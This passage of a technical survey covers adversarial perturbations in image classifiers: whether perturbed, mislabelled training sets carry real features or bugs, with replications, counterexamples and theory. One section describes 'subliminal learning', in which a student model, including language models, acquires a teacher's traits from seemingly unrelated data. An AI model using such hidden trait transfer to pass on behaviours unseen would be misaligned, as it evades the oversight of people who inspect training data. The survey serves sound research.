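The new model gives x₁ a negative weight, although x₁ is higher in class +1, because this cancels some of the variation in x₂ that doesn't help to predict the target t. In the perturbed data, x₂ is the sum of a part that depends on the original class, some noise, and a part of almost ε that points towards the target. Only the last of these helps to predict t. The coordinate x₁ barely predicts t by itself, but it is correlated with the original class, so subtracting a little of it from x₂ removes some of the part that depends on that class.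 The best amount to subtract is the covariance of the two coordinates divided by the variance of x₁, or 0.2/2 = 0.1, and x₂ − 0.1x₁ has the direction (−1, 10). The slight difference from 10.1 comes from the small part of the perturbation along x₁.

In the previous section's terms, x₁ acts as a suppressor variable. The new model has learned to discount the visible class, which helped on its training set but lowers its accuracy on clean data, where the visible class is the right answer. Using x₂ alone would give 97.7% accuracy.

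With two classes, fixed targets mean that every label is flipped, so t = −y. Inputs labelled t then come from the class with mean −tμ, and the attack has moved them by εtu. Their new mean is t(εu − μ), and their spread within the class is still Σ. As before, the best weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the mean:

v = Σ⁻¹(εu − μ) = εΣ⁻¹u − w

The last step uses w = Σ⁻¹μ. On clean data, the new model beats guessing if its score is positive at the mean of class +1, that is, if v · μ > 0. Since u · Σ⁻¹μ = u · w = ‖w‖,

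v · μ = ε‖w‖ − w · μ

and the condition becomes

ε > w · μ / ‖w‖ = 5/20.02 ≈ 0.25

This is the distance from the class mean to the source model's boundary. The new model learns the true classes only if the attack moves the average input across that boundary.

| Budget ε, flipped labels | Direction of the new model | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−1, −10.1) | 2% |
| 0.2 | (−1, −0.03) | 16% |
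| 0.25 | (−1, 5.0) | 50% |
| 0.3 | (−1, 10.1) | 76% |
| 0.5 | (−1, 30.7) | 94% |

At a budget of 0.2, the attack almost exactly cancels the difference between the classes in x₂. That leaves x₁, which has the wrong sign because of the flipped labels, so the new model is wrong as often as x₁ is normally right. Above 0.2 the sign of x₂ reverses, and at 0.25 the two coordinates balance. At larger budgets x₂ dominates and accuracy approaches 98%.

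No such threshold exists for random targets, where v · μ is always positive because M⁻¹μ points in the same direction as w and w · u cannot be negative.

The example also reproduces the pattern that Ilyas and colleagues found with the robust source model. If the source model uses only x₁, it is robust but less accurate. With random targets, the new model's direction is then (1, −4) and its clean accuracy is 57%, a little better than guessing. With flipped labels and a budget of 0.25, its accuracy is about 1%, because the perturbations barely change x₁ and do not change x₂, so the new model learns the flipped rule. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with flipped labels. The threshold in the example would be a budget of 5.

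### Faint robust features in the perturbations

The scores of 57% and 25.2% are slightly puzzling if models can learn from perturbations only through non-robust features, because the source model was robust in both cases and the new models still learned something that holds on clean data.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed an explanation that also applies to ordinary source models. An attack can't reverse a robust feature within the budget, but it can push the feature slightly towards the target class. With random targets, the robust feature is otherwise unrelated to the label, so this slight push creates a correlation. The new network might then learn that feature, which appears at full strength in clean photographs.

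To test this, Goh needed features that were certain to be robust. He took a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores. For linear features, robustness can be calculated exactly and doesn't depend on how good an attack is. Since the definition of a robust feature covers only two classes, he proposed two versions for ten:

- the feature remains at least not negatively correlated with one of the classes under the worst L2 perturbation of size 0.25, or
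- the feature comes from a model whose predictions stay the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images.

His ten features met both conditions. He then computed these features for the perturbed photographs, trained a linear classifier to predict the target labels from them, and tested it on clean photographs. It scored 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with fixed ones.

Goh concluded that robust features account for a non-trivial part of the random-target result, and called his figure a weak lower bound because nonlinear features might recover more. He found no sign of leakage with fixed targets. A score below 10% means that the robust features led the classifier away from the correct answer, which is expected when every visible object has the wrong label. He thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy with fixed targets, as Ilyas and colleagues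 claim.

One of Goh's comparison figures seems to be a mistake. He gives the scores as 23.5% "out of 88%" for random targets and 6.81% "out of 44%" for fixed targets. The second total matches the 43.7% for fixed targets on CIFAR-10. For random targets on CIFAR-10, however, the August 2019 version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues gives 63.3%. The Restricted ImageNet figure, in the next column of the same table, rounds to 88%, as does the 87.68% scored by the CIFAR-10 network trained on one of the other datasets, described below. Goh may have read the wrong entry or used an earlier draft. The leak looks larger when measured against 63.3%, because the linear classifier's 13.5 points above guessing are then about a quarter of the network's 53.3, instead of about a sixth with the 88% total.

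The distances also differ. Goh certified his features at 0.25, but the attack that made the dataset had a budget of 0.5, so some of the features he called robust may not be robust at the larger budget.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and said it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target dataset. They illustrated it with the robust cat-and-dog feature from earlier, which an attack can shift by at most 0.1. With random targets, a full shift raises the feature's correlation with the new label from 0 to 0.1. A classifier that uses this feature matches only half of its training labels but classifies every clean cat and dog correctly. With flipped labels, the correlation is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and the leak is far too small to change its sign.

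The running example shows why it is hard to tell from a test like Goh's how much of a model's accuracy comes from leaked robust features. With random targets and a budget of 0.25, the attack shifts x₁ by about 0.0125 towards the target. A model that sees only x₁ would eventually give it a small positive weight and classify 84% of clean inputs correctly, though it would take about 13,000 examples for the shift to equal the sampling error. A model that sees both coordinates gives x₁ a negative weight. If the attack moved only x₂, so that nothing leaked into x₁, this full model's accuracy would fall from 76.3% to 76.0%. The robust feature can therefore be learned, and the model restricted to it scores higher than the full model, but the leak contributes almost nothing to the full model's accuracy. A deep network may behave differently, but Goh's score of 23.5% measures what a network could have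 learned from robust features, which may differ from what it did learn.

Fixed targets avoid the problem, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%. It probably understates how well a network can classify using non-robust features, since the network had to learn them from images whose visible objects were consistently paired with the wrong labels.

### Copying a model's internal representation

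Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets without choosing target classes. They used the activations in the last layer before a network's output, which are the numbers from which the network computes its class scores. If g(x) is this list of numbers for a photograph x, they started from another training photograph x₀, chosen at random, and changed its pixels to minimise

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the changed image. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, with no limit on the total change except that the pixels had to remain valid. They stored x_r with the label of x. Because x₀ has nothing to do with that label, features that the network doesn't use should be uninformative in the new set, provided that the optimisation leaves them alone.

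How the changed image looked depended on which network's representation they copied. When g came from an adversarially trained network, the image came to look like x, so its label looked right to a person, but with an ordinary network it still looked more like x₀, and the label looked wrong. They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
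|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on clean CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on clean CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the set copied from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the set copied from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on the set copied from the robust network made a new network considerably robust, although the training involved no attacks. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that some standard component of training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The result supports that conclusion, but the new network was far less robust than the original robust network, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew. At a budget of 0.25, the new network was 77.33% accurate on perturbed versions of its own training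 images, 62.49% on perturbed versions of new images made by the same procedure, and 48.27% on perturbed CIFAR-10 test photographs. Some robustness was therefore lost because the images were unseen, and some because real photographs differ from the constructed ones.

The set copied from the ordinary network resembles the perturbed photographs with random targets, but produced a much more accurate network (87.68% compared with 63.3%). Each of its images imitates the full representation of a particular photograph, whereas the targeted attack only raises the probability of a class, and the size of the change is not limited. Either difference could explain the gain. The starting photographs are also unrelated to the labels, so robust features can leak into this set as they can with random targets. Starting from random noise instead of a photograph reduced the accuracy to 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues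 tentatively attribute this drop to the images being too unlike real ones. With the robust network, starting from noise reduced accuracy only slightly, to 84.10%.

To test whether the images encode the weights of the network that produced them, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with other architectures on the two sets and reported the same results. This makes such encoding unlikely, but the new networks could still be imitating the original network's behaviour. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) interprets the perturbation experiments this way, as cases of learning from a model's errors.

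### Architectures that learn more are easier to attack

If perturbations alter features that many networks learn from the same data, perturbations computed on one network should fool another to the extent that the two share those features. They should also be useful for training that other network. Ilyas and colleagues compared the two effects for five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-target set made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on clean photographs. They also trained a separate network of each architecture on ordinary data and counted how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it.

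Architectures that learned more from the perturbed set were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. This was still true when an attack counted as successful only if the second network predicted the intended target class. That measure is more relevant here, because a network can misclassify a damaged image without detecting any features of the target class.

The comparison covers only five architectures and doesn't separate the effect of features in the data from the effect of similarity between networks. An architecture that resembles the source model might learn more from that model's perturbations, and misclassify images because of them more often, because the two networks process images in similar ways.

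### Later replications

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated all four CIFAR-10 constructions with a ResNet-50. Random targets gave 62.0% accuracy, close to the original 63.3%. Fixed targets gave 33.4%, about ten points below the original but more than three times chance. The fixed-target test, which is the harder of the two, therefore seems to depend more on the set-up. The set copied from an ordinary network gave 81.5%, and the one copied from a robust network gave 84.5%.

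The network trained on the robust set was only partly robust. Under L∞ attacks, it was 42.2% accurate at a budget of 3/255 and 2.0% accurate at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate. To find out why, Crawford and colleagues repeated the copying procedure using this network's representation. The new images looked like their starting photographs, as they do when the representation comes from an ordinary network. Non-robust features had apparently returned, even though the training images came from a robust model. Their explanation is that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again. A dataset built this way therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

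In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended the random-target experiment from everyday photographs to five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue slides and chest X-rays. They used a WideResNet, a ResNet variant with more channels in each layer, and an L∞ budget of 4/255. They perturbed only images that the source model had classified correctly. Because some classes are much larger than others, they measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes.

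On all five sets, the new networks did clearly better than guessing on new images from the same source. Their accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. They remained well above chance when the perturbation budget was doubled. But most of them did only marginally better than guessing on test images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions.

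Mouton and colleagues conclude that their networks must have used only non-robust features. Random targets don't support so strong a claim, because they allow the leak that Goh described, and the study has no fixed-target version to rule it out. PneumoniaMNIST may be an exception. It has only two classes, so if the target always differed from the original class, the random choice was a fixed flip, and the result of 81.62% would count as passing the harder, fixed-target test.

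Both replications use convolutional networks, as the original experiments did. Mouton and colleagues expect vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to behave similarly, but have not tested this.

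## Whether the signal comes from the data or from the attacked model

In the relabelling experiments, a new network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels classified clean photographs well above chance. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that the network had learned patterns from the perturbations that distinguish the classes in the data. Because the source model's gradients supplied those patterns, they concluded that the source model, an ordinary classifier, relies on them when it classifies clean photographs.

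Each step could fail. The new network might get its information from the choice of images and labels rather than from the perturbations. It might recover the source model's behaviour rather than facts about the data. Or the source model might respond to a pattern it doesn't need.

Engstrom and colleagues describe two hypotheses as possible worlds. In "World 1", adversarial perturbations exploit bugs. The classifier relies on some quantity that doesn't help it classify new photographs, perhaps because it overfitted or because a high-dimensional space allows so many errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) supports a version of this hypothesis. For a simple synthetic dataset, it proves a bound, valid for any model, that connects the error rate with the average distance to the nearest misclassified input. Vulnerability on that dataset therefore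 follows from ordinary test error.

In "World 2", perturbations exploit features that are useful on clean data but fragile. Engstrom and colleagues argue that perturbation learning would fail if World 1 explained all perturbations. They say they never meant to claim that all perturbations exploit features, or that the dataset alone causes the vulnerability.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

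Nakkiran set out to make perturbations that are purely bugs. Ordinary attacks seemed unsuitable, because an attack that turns a dog into a plane probably makes the picture bluer. Planes usually appear against the sky, so blue is evidence for "plane" in any classifier. To cancel such shared evidence, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and included them in the attack:

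xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · [ ∇ₓL(f, xₖ, t) + (1/10) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xₖ, y) ] )

Here f is the source model, f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks, t is the target label and y is the original class. The first gradient moves the image towards the target class on the source model. The second keeps it in the original class on the other ten.

He then measured how often another newly trained ResNet-18 also gave the target class. He repeated the fixed-target experiment and tested the resulting network on clean photographs, both with the correct labels and with labels shifted by one class.

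| Attack | Success on the source model | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after perturbation learning, correct labels | Same network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In one experiment, the perturbations fooled the source model almost every time but hardly affected other networks. A network trained on them learned to recognise the visible objects and give each one the label of the next class. So a perturbation that works on one model doesn't necessarily contain anything true of the data.

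Nakkiran's L2 budget was 2.5, five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, so his results don't establish that pure bugs fit within the original budget. Even with the larger budget, training on ordinary perturbations led to 33.2% accuracy, compared with 43.7% in the original experiment, though he also used a smaller network and only ten attack steps.

The 2.8% is also hard to interpret, because the second gradient can add evidence for the original class as well as suppress evidence for the target class. The added evidence can take whatever form the ten networks respond to, and with fixed targets it always comes with the wrong label. Random targets avoid this problem. Crawford and colleagues tried both versions. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations. The 11.3%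 is more informative, because it is so close to the accuracy of guessing that the perturbations can have contained almost nothing about their target classes that carries over to clean photographs.

Adding a third coordinate, x₃, to the running example shows where such perturbations could come from. Suppose x₃ is zero for every clean input. A training step adds a multiple of the input to the weights, so the weight on x₃ keeps its random starting value unless the training method also shrinks the weights. If the source model ends with weights in proportion to (1, 20, 20), its clean accuracy is still 98.7%, but an attacker can change its answer at the class mean by moving x₃ alone by 0.25.

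An ordinary attack on this model follows the gradient and moves x₂ and x₃ equally. Other models have the same weights on x₁ and x₂ but different leftover weights on x₃, which average roughly zero across models. Nakkiran's second gradient therefore opposes the movement in x₁ and x₂ and leaves a push along x₃.

A new model trained on inputs with only x₃ perturbed learns to predict the label from x₃. With random targets, the first training step from zero weights gives weights proportional to (0, 0, ε), which are useless on clean inputs. With flipped labels, the first step gives (−1, −0.2, ε), and the model classifies only 15% of clean inputs correctly because it applies the flipped rule to them. These outcomes correspond to the 11.3% and 7.8% accuracies on CIFAR-10.

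In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that Nakkiran's perturbations are bugs, but see the result as support for their own view. Networks don't learn from these perturbations, and the perturbations don't transfer. This fits their earlier finding that architectures that learn more from perturbations are also more vulnerable to transferred attacks. They also point out that their fixed-target network followed the perturbations more often than the visible objects. The opposite happened in Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, where the network agreed with the correct labels 23.7% of the time and with the shifted labels 40.4% of the time, so the visible objects had the greater influence.

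### Fragility caused by noisy labels

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset whose classes have no fragile differences, at least under any definition based on the geometry of the data. (He considers the definition of Ilyas and colleagues vacuous.) Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (pixel values of +1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel. 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that takes the sign of the average pixel value identifies the colour under any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9.

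He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed the network's prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without wrong labels, training would not require the network to label two white squares differently. Pixel noise is needed because all white squares would otherwise be identical, and no network could fit the wrong labels. To fit the labels when both are present, the network must output "black" for some white squares and "white" for others that are nearly the same, so its output must change steeply over short distances. Nakkiran attributes the fragility to this steepness.

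Engstrom and colleagues call this a neat real-world demonstration that overfitting can produce adversarial examples. They also use it to support their claim that data matter, since the same kind of network stays robust on these images if the labels are clean. The experiment with squares shows that vulnerability can arise without a fragile feature, but it doesn't measure how much of a CIFAR-10 network's vulnerability arises this way. Nearly all the information in a photograph of a frog is harder to extract than the colour of a square, so a photograph can contain more faint features.

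### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace doubted that the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training photographs. He then trained a new ResNet-18 on only the 18,768 unaltered photographs that the first model had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels. The new model reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

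Wallace's second experiment used training images from a different task. A small convolutional network classified the handwritten digits of MNIST with 99.1% accuracy, and he used it to label the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.5% when he rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

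Wallace interprets both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, which means training one model to imitate another model's outputs. The source model chose the wrong labels, or helped create inputs that fit them, so the training set contains information about that model.

In a third experiment, Wallace scattered 32 points over a square, labelled them at random and trained a small network until it fitted them all. He then perturbed each point until the network's prediction changed, and trained a second network on the perturbed points with the new labels. When tested on the unperturbed points, the second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32. Fair coin flips would match at least that many about 1% of the time. Because the labels were random, position does not predict class beyond those 32 points, so the second network must have recovered part of the first network's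 decision boundary. However, this test used the first network's own training points, and on new points with new random labels, neither network could do better than guessing.

Perturbation learning can transmit features of the source model that are not features of the data, but those don't raise accuracy on photographs that the source model never trained on. The test accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured therefore reflects only the transmitted features that are also features of the data.

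The running example helps explain why a model can learn from another model's mistakes. When the best classifier, with weights (1, 20), mislabels an input, that input's coordinates taken together look more like the other class. The inputs of class −1 that it labels +1 have a mean of about (0.16, 0.03), on the positive side of the boundary. A least-squares fit to the mislabeled inputs, with their wrong labels, gives weights exactly proportional to the source model's (1, 20).

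The result is different if the source model uses only x₁. Its mistakes have an x₁ typical of the wrong class and an x₂ typical of the right one, so a classifier fitted to them gives x₂ a negative weight. The new weights are about (2.6, −20), and clean accuracy is 34%. (A classifier trained on enough of these mistakes until it fits every label would learn to use the sign of x₁ again.) A classifier can therefore learn the classes from a model's mistakes when the misclassified inputs really resemble the classes that the model assigns, but not from mistakes in general.

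Engstrom and colleagues explain Wallace's CIFAR-10 result in a similar way. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which is often right on clean photographs. Here the picture already contained evidence for the wrong label, but when the attack's targets are chosen at random, the only systematic evidence for the label comes from the attack. Wallace's result therefore shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but not what it learns from when perturbations are present.

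They also argue that the new networks can't have been distilling the source model by copying its weights, because the results hold across architectures. The networks could still be distilling its features, but this is equivalent to their own hypothesis, since copying features helps on the test set only if those features are useful. They also deny that a model's labels are always enough to recover it. Slightly more labelled points than input dimensions may be enough for a linear classifier, but a deep network can fit a training set in far more ways. They cite Milli and colleagues, who failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

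Their best argument is Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels match the source model's predictions on nearly every perturbed image, as they do in an ordinary perturbation learning set. Yet a new network trained on it doesn't recover the source model's behaviour on clean photographs, so calling the process "distillation" doesn't predict which of the two datasets will work. Their argument about the number of labelled points is weaker, because clothing pictures were enough to reproduce a digit classifier with 91% accuracy. Whether labels transmit a model's behaviour evidently depends on the inputs.

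The new network gets its information through the source model, as Wallace claims, but whatever raises its test accuracy is something the source model learned from the data, as Engstrom and colleagues claim.

### Signals that depend on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. This effect, which they named subliminal learning, depends on details of the source model. Most of the experiments use language models, but one version uses small image networks.

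Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the image version 100 times. The teacher and student started with identical random weights. Each had ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs, then trained the student to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit or a digit label, but it classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an accuracy of over 50% for the original experiment.

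For a single small step, theory explains why this works. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after training. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights. On a noise image, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

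η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student's step therefore doesn't go against the direction in which the teacher moved. If the teacher moved by one small step that reduced its loss on digits, the student's step will also tend to reduce that loss.

Training takes many steps, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Kitkana and Arora found that on about 78% of steps, the student's gradient still pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit classification. The average cosine between the student's gradient and the digit-classification gradient was only 0.0075. When they removed this small shared component at each step, the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%.

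If the student and teacher start from different random weights, most of the distance between them comes from that initial difference, and the argument fails. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network with one hidden layer. The student reached 75.16% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% when it didn't. The paper also found that noise images transmitted more than real digits did.

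This mechanism can't explain perturbation learning, because the new network starts from fresh random weights and may have a different architecture. Wallace's clothing experiment also worked with a new network. The difference is probably in the outputs. The label "8" has the same meaning for both of Wallace's networks, whereas an auxiliary output is connected to the digits only through the random weights that teacher and student share. Perturbation learning uses real class labels, so a second network can use the signal without being a near copy of the first.

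In language models, the dependence on shared weights is less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teacher models a preference for an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on those. They counted a student as affected if its probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control student. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, and the median rise in probability was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had been pretrained from different starting weights, with the data in a different order, 19% were affected, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

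Simple statistics in the data can also transmit a trait, even where shared weights make a large difference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, each drawn as often as the teacher had used it to begin a sequence. In three Pythia models, the new sequences still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect. In studies of perturbation learning, it is better to give the new network independent starting weights, because we might learn nothing about photographs from success with shared ones.

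### The dimpled manifold account

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains adversarial perturbations geometrically. It starts from the observation that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes only on this surface, and training can make that easier by using the many directions perpendicular to the surface.

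They propose that training has two phases. In the first, the decision boundary quickly moves close to the whole image surface. In the second, it develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The boundary remains very close to the surface, and the classifier's output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the surface. An attack crosses the boundary by leaving the surface, which would explain why the change is small and looks like noise.

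They explain the relabelling result with two classes, cats and guacamoles. In their picture, the images lie on a flat sheet at height 0, and a network classifies points above its boundary as "cat" and points below it as "guacamole". After ordinary training, the boundary passes at height −ε under the cats and +ε over the guacamoles. An attack moves each cat down to −2ε and each guacamole up to +2ε, and the experimenter swaps the labels. When a new network trains on these displaced images, its boundary first moves close to them and then retreats from each by ε. It ends up at the same heights as the first network's boundary, so clean cats fall on the "cat" side again.

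The new boundary doesn't have to take this shape. A flat boundary at height 0 also separates the displaced images, with a margin of 2ε instead of ε. Clean images would lie on that boundary, so the new network would have learned nothing about them. In the running example, x₃ is a perpendicular direction, and a model trained on perturbations in x₃ alone fails in this way. The explanation therefore depends on the new network repeating the two phases near the displaced images instead of finding the simpler boundary.

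Nakkiran's results are also difficult for this account to explain. His perturbations cross the source model's boundary as reliably as ordinary ones, but models don't learn from them. Explaining this difference would require identifying which perpendicular directions different networks share, and Shamir and colleagues list transfer between networks as their main open problem.

They support the geometric picture with measurements. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and split PGD perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the surface was small and often made sense to a person, such as coloring grass blue to turn a plane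 into a ship, but it barely changed the classifier's outputs. The perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the predicted class.

This seems to favour the view that the signal comes from bugs in the attacked model, since a direction in which natural images never vary can't contain a useful feature of them. But Shamir and colleagues note that compression mainly removes fine detail, so the perpendicular part of the perturbations may include faint textures found in real photographs. They call the two accounts complementary and associate the perpendicular directions with non-robust features. Training new networks on each part of the perturbations separately would be a better test than looking at the parts.

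### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of perturbation is by comparing the attacked network with four others, trained in the same way from different random weights. They averaged the four networks' predictions for the original image, did the same for the attacked image, and computed the distance between the two averages. They then divided that distance by the typical distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to the perturbation as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

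The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. All of these attacks used 100 steps of targeted PGD under an L∞ budget. The last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Budget | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
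| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful perturbations are bugs at the smallest budget, but hardly any are at 8/255. Nakkiran could still fool the source model 98.6% of the time at 8/255 with perturbations that did not fool other networks. Bugs therefore exist at that budget, but ordinary PGD seldom produces them. Crawford and colleagues suggest that features of the data shape the loss during training, so the gradient tends to follow them once the budget is large enough.

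Sharpness-aware training reduced the number of bugs but didn't make the features more robust. The measure of feature robustness was the average L2 size of the smallest perturbation that changed the class when the attack could follow only the gradients of the other four networks. It was 0.38 after both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 after adversarial training. So one weakness can change without the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all adversarial perturbations have one cause.

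A further experiment altered perturbed images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes from the network's training. The network still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the images perturbed by ordinary PGD. With Nakkiran's kind of perturbation, it predicted the target class for only 3.9% of the images and returned to the original class for 85.7%. This test is informative because it involves no second network. A pattern that survives cropping and rotation is at least more like a feature of the target class than a flaw in the network at one particular input.

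The score's main weakness is that it counts anything several similar networks respond to as a feature of the data. The four comparison networks share an architecture and a training method with the attacked one, so a flaw common to all five would count as a feature. The retraining results suggest that this usually isn't the case, since a shared flaw wouldn't help on clean photographs. Crawford and colleagues also expect bugs and features to form a continuum, and warn that the score may not work for architectures whose results vary widely between training runs.

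### When perturbations inform about clean data

Perturbations can teach a new model about clean data only if the source model learned something general. Wallace's network with 32 random labels had learned nothing general, so its perturbations could teach a new model only that network's own decision boundary. The attack must also be able to use patterns that separately trained networks share. An experimenter can check this before retraining by counting how often a network with different starting weights, and preferably a different architecture, classifies the perturbed images as the target class.

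The perturbation budget also matters. The original experiments used an L2 budget of 0.5, which is above the average of 0.38 that Crawford and colleagues needed to change features. By contrast, a dataset made at an L∞ budget of 1/255 would probably consist largely of bugs and failed attacks. Fixed targets give the clearest result because they rule out most of the leakage from robust features.

When these conditions hold, as they did for Ilyas and colleagues, the first two steps of their inference are well supported. The third step, which infers what the source model relies on from the perturbations, is less secure. The source model with weights (1, 20, 20) responds equally to x₂ and x₃, but setting x₂ to zero in clean inputs lowers its accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%, while x₃ is already zero in those inputs and contributes nothing. Perturbation learning can show that x₂ is useful to a new model,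 but researchers would have to remove a pattern from clean photographs and test the source model again to find out how much that model depends on it.

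## Why training on mislabelled perturbed inputs can recover the clean classifier

In the two-dimensional example, a linear model trained on perturbed inputs with random targets learned much of the clean classifier, because only the perturbations agreed with the labels. Kumano and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) that the same can happen in a neural network with one hidden layer. Their proof requires training inputs almost at right angles to one another. A second paper by the same group drops this requirement but needs a very wide network. Both papers deal with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Their theorems give conditions under which the network trained on perturbed inputs agrees with the network trained on clean data, but they don't guarantee that either network is accurate.

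### A network with a linear boundary

The first proof builds on a theorem of Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), from *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*. In the version that Kumano and colleagues use, half of the m hidden units add to the score and the other half subtract from it:

f(x) = (1/√m) · [ Σⱼ φ(vⱼ · x) − Σⱼ φ(uⱼ · x) ]

Here φ is the leaky ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope γ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the vectors vⱼ and uⱼ. It uses the exponential or logistic loss, takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow), and continues forever.

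The theorem requires the N training inputs to be nearly orthogonal. If they all have length R, the condition is

|xᵢ · xₖ| ≤ γ³R² / (3N) for every pair i ≠ k

Earlier work showed that once the training loss is low enough, the weights of such a network converge to a fixed direction. This direction satisfies the first-order conditions for finding the smallest weights with y · f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. Each hidden unit's weight vector is then a weighted sum of the training inputs. The coefficient of input i is the product of a number λᵢ ≥ 0, the input's label, the slope of the hidden unit at that input, and the unit's output weight.

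Near-orthogonality determines the slopes. When a hidden unit's weight vector is multiplied by a training input, that input's own term in the sum outweighs all the others together. Every unit that adds to the score is therefore on its steep side for inputs of class +1 and on its shallow side for class −1, and the reverse holds for units that subtract. All the adding units end up with the same vector v, and all the subtracting units with the same vector u:

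v = (1/√m) · ( Σ₊ λᵢxᵢ − γ Σ₋ λᵢxᵢ )

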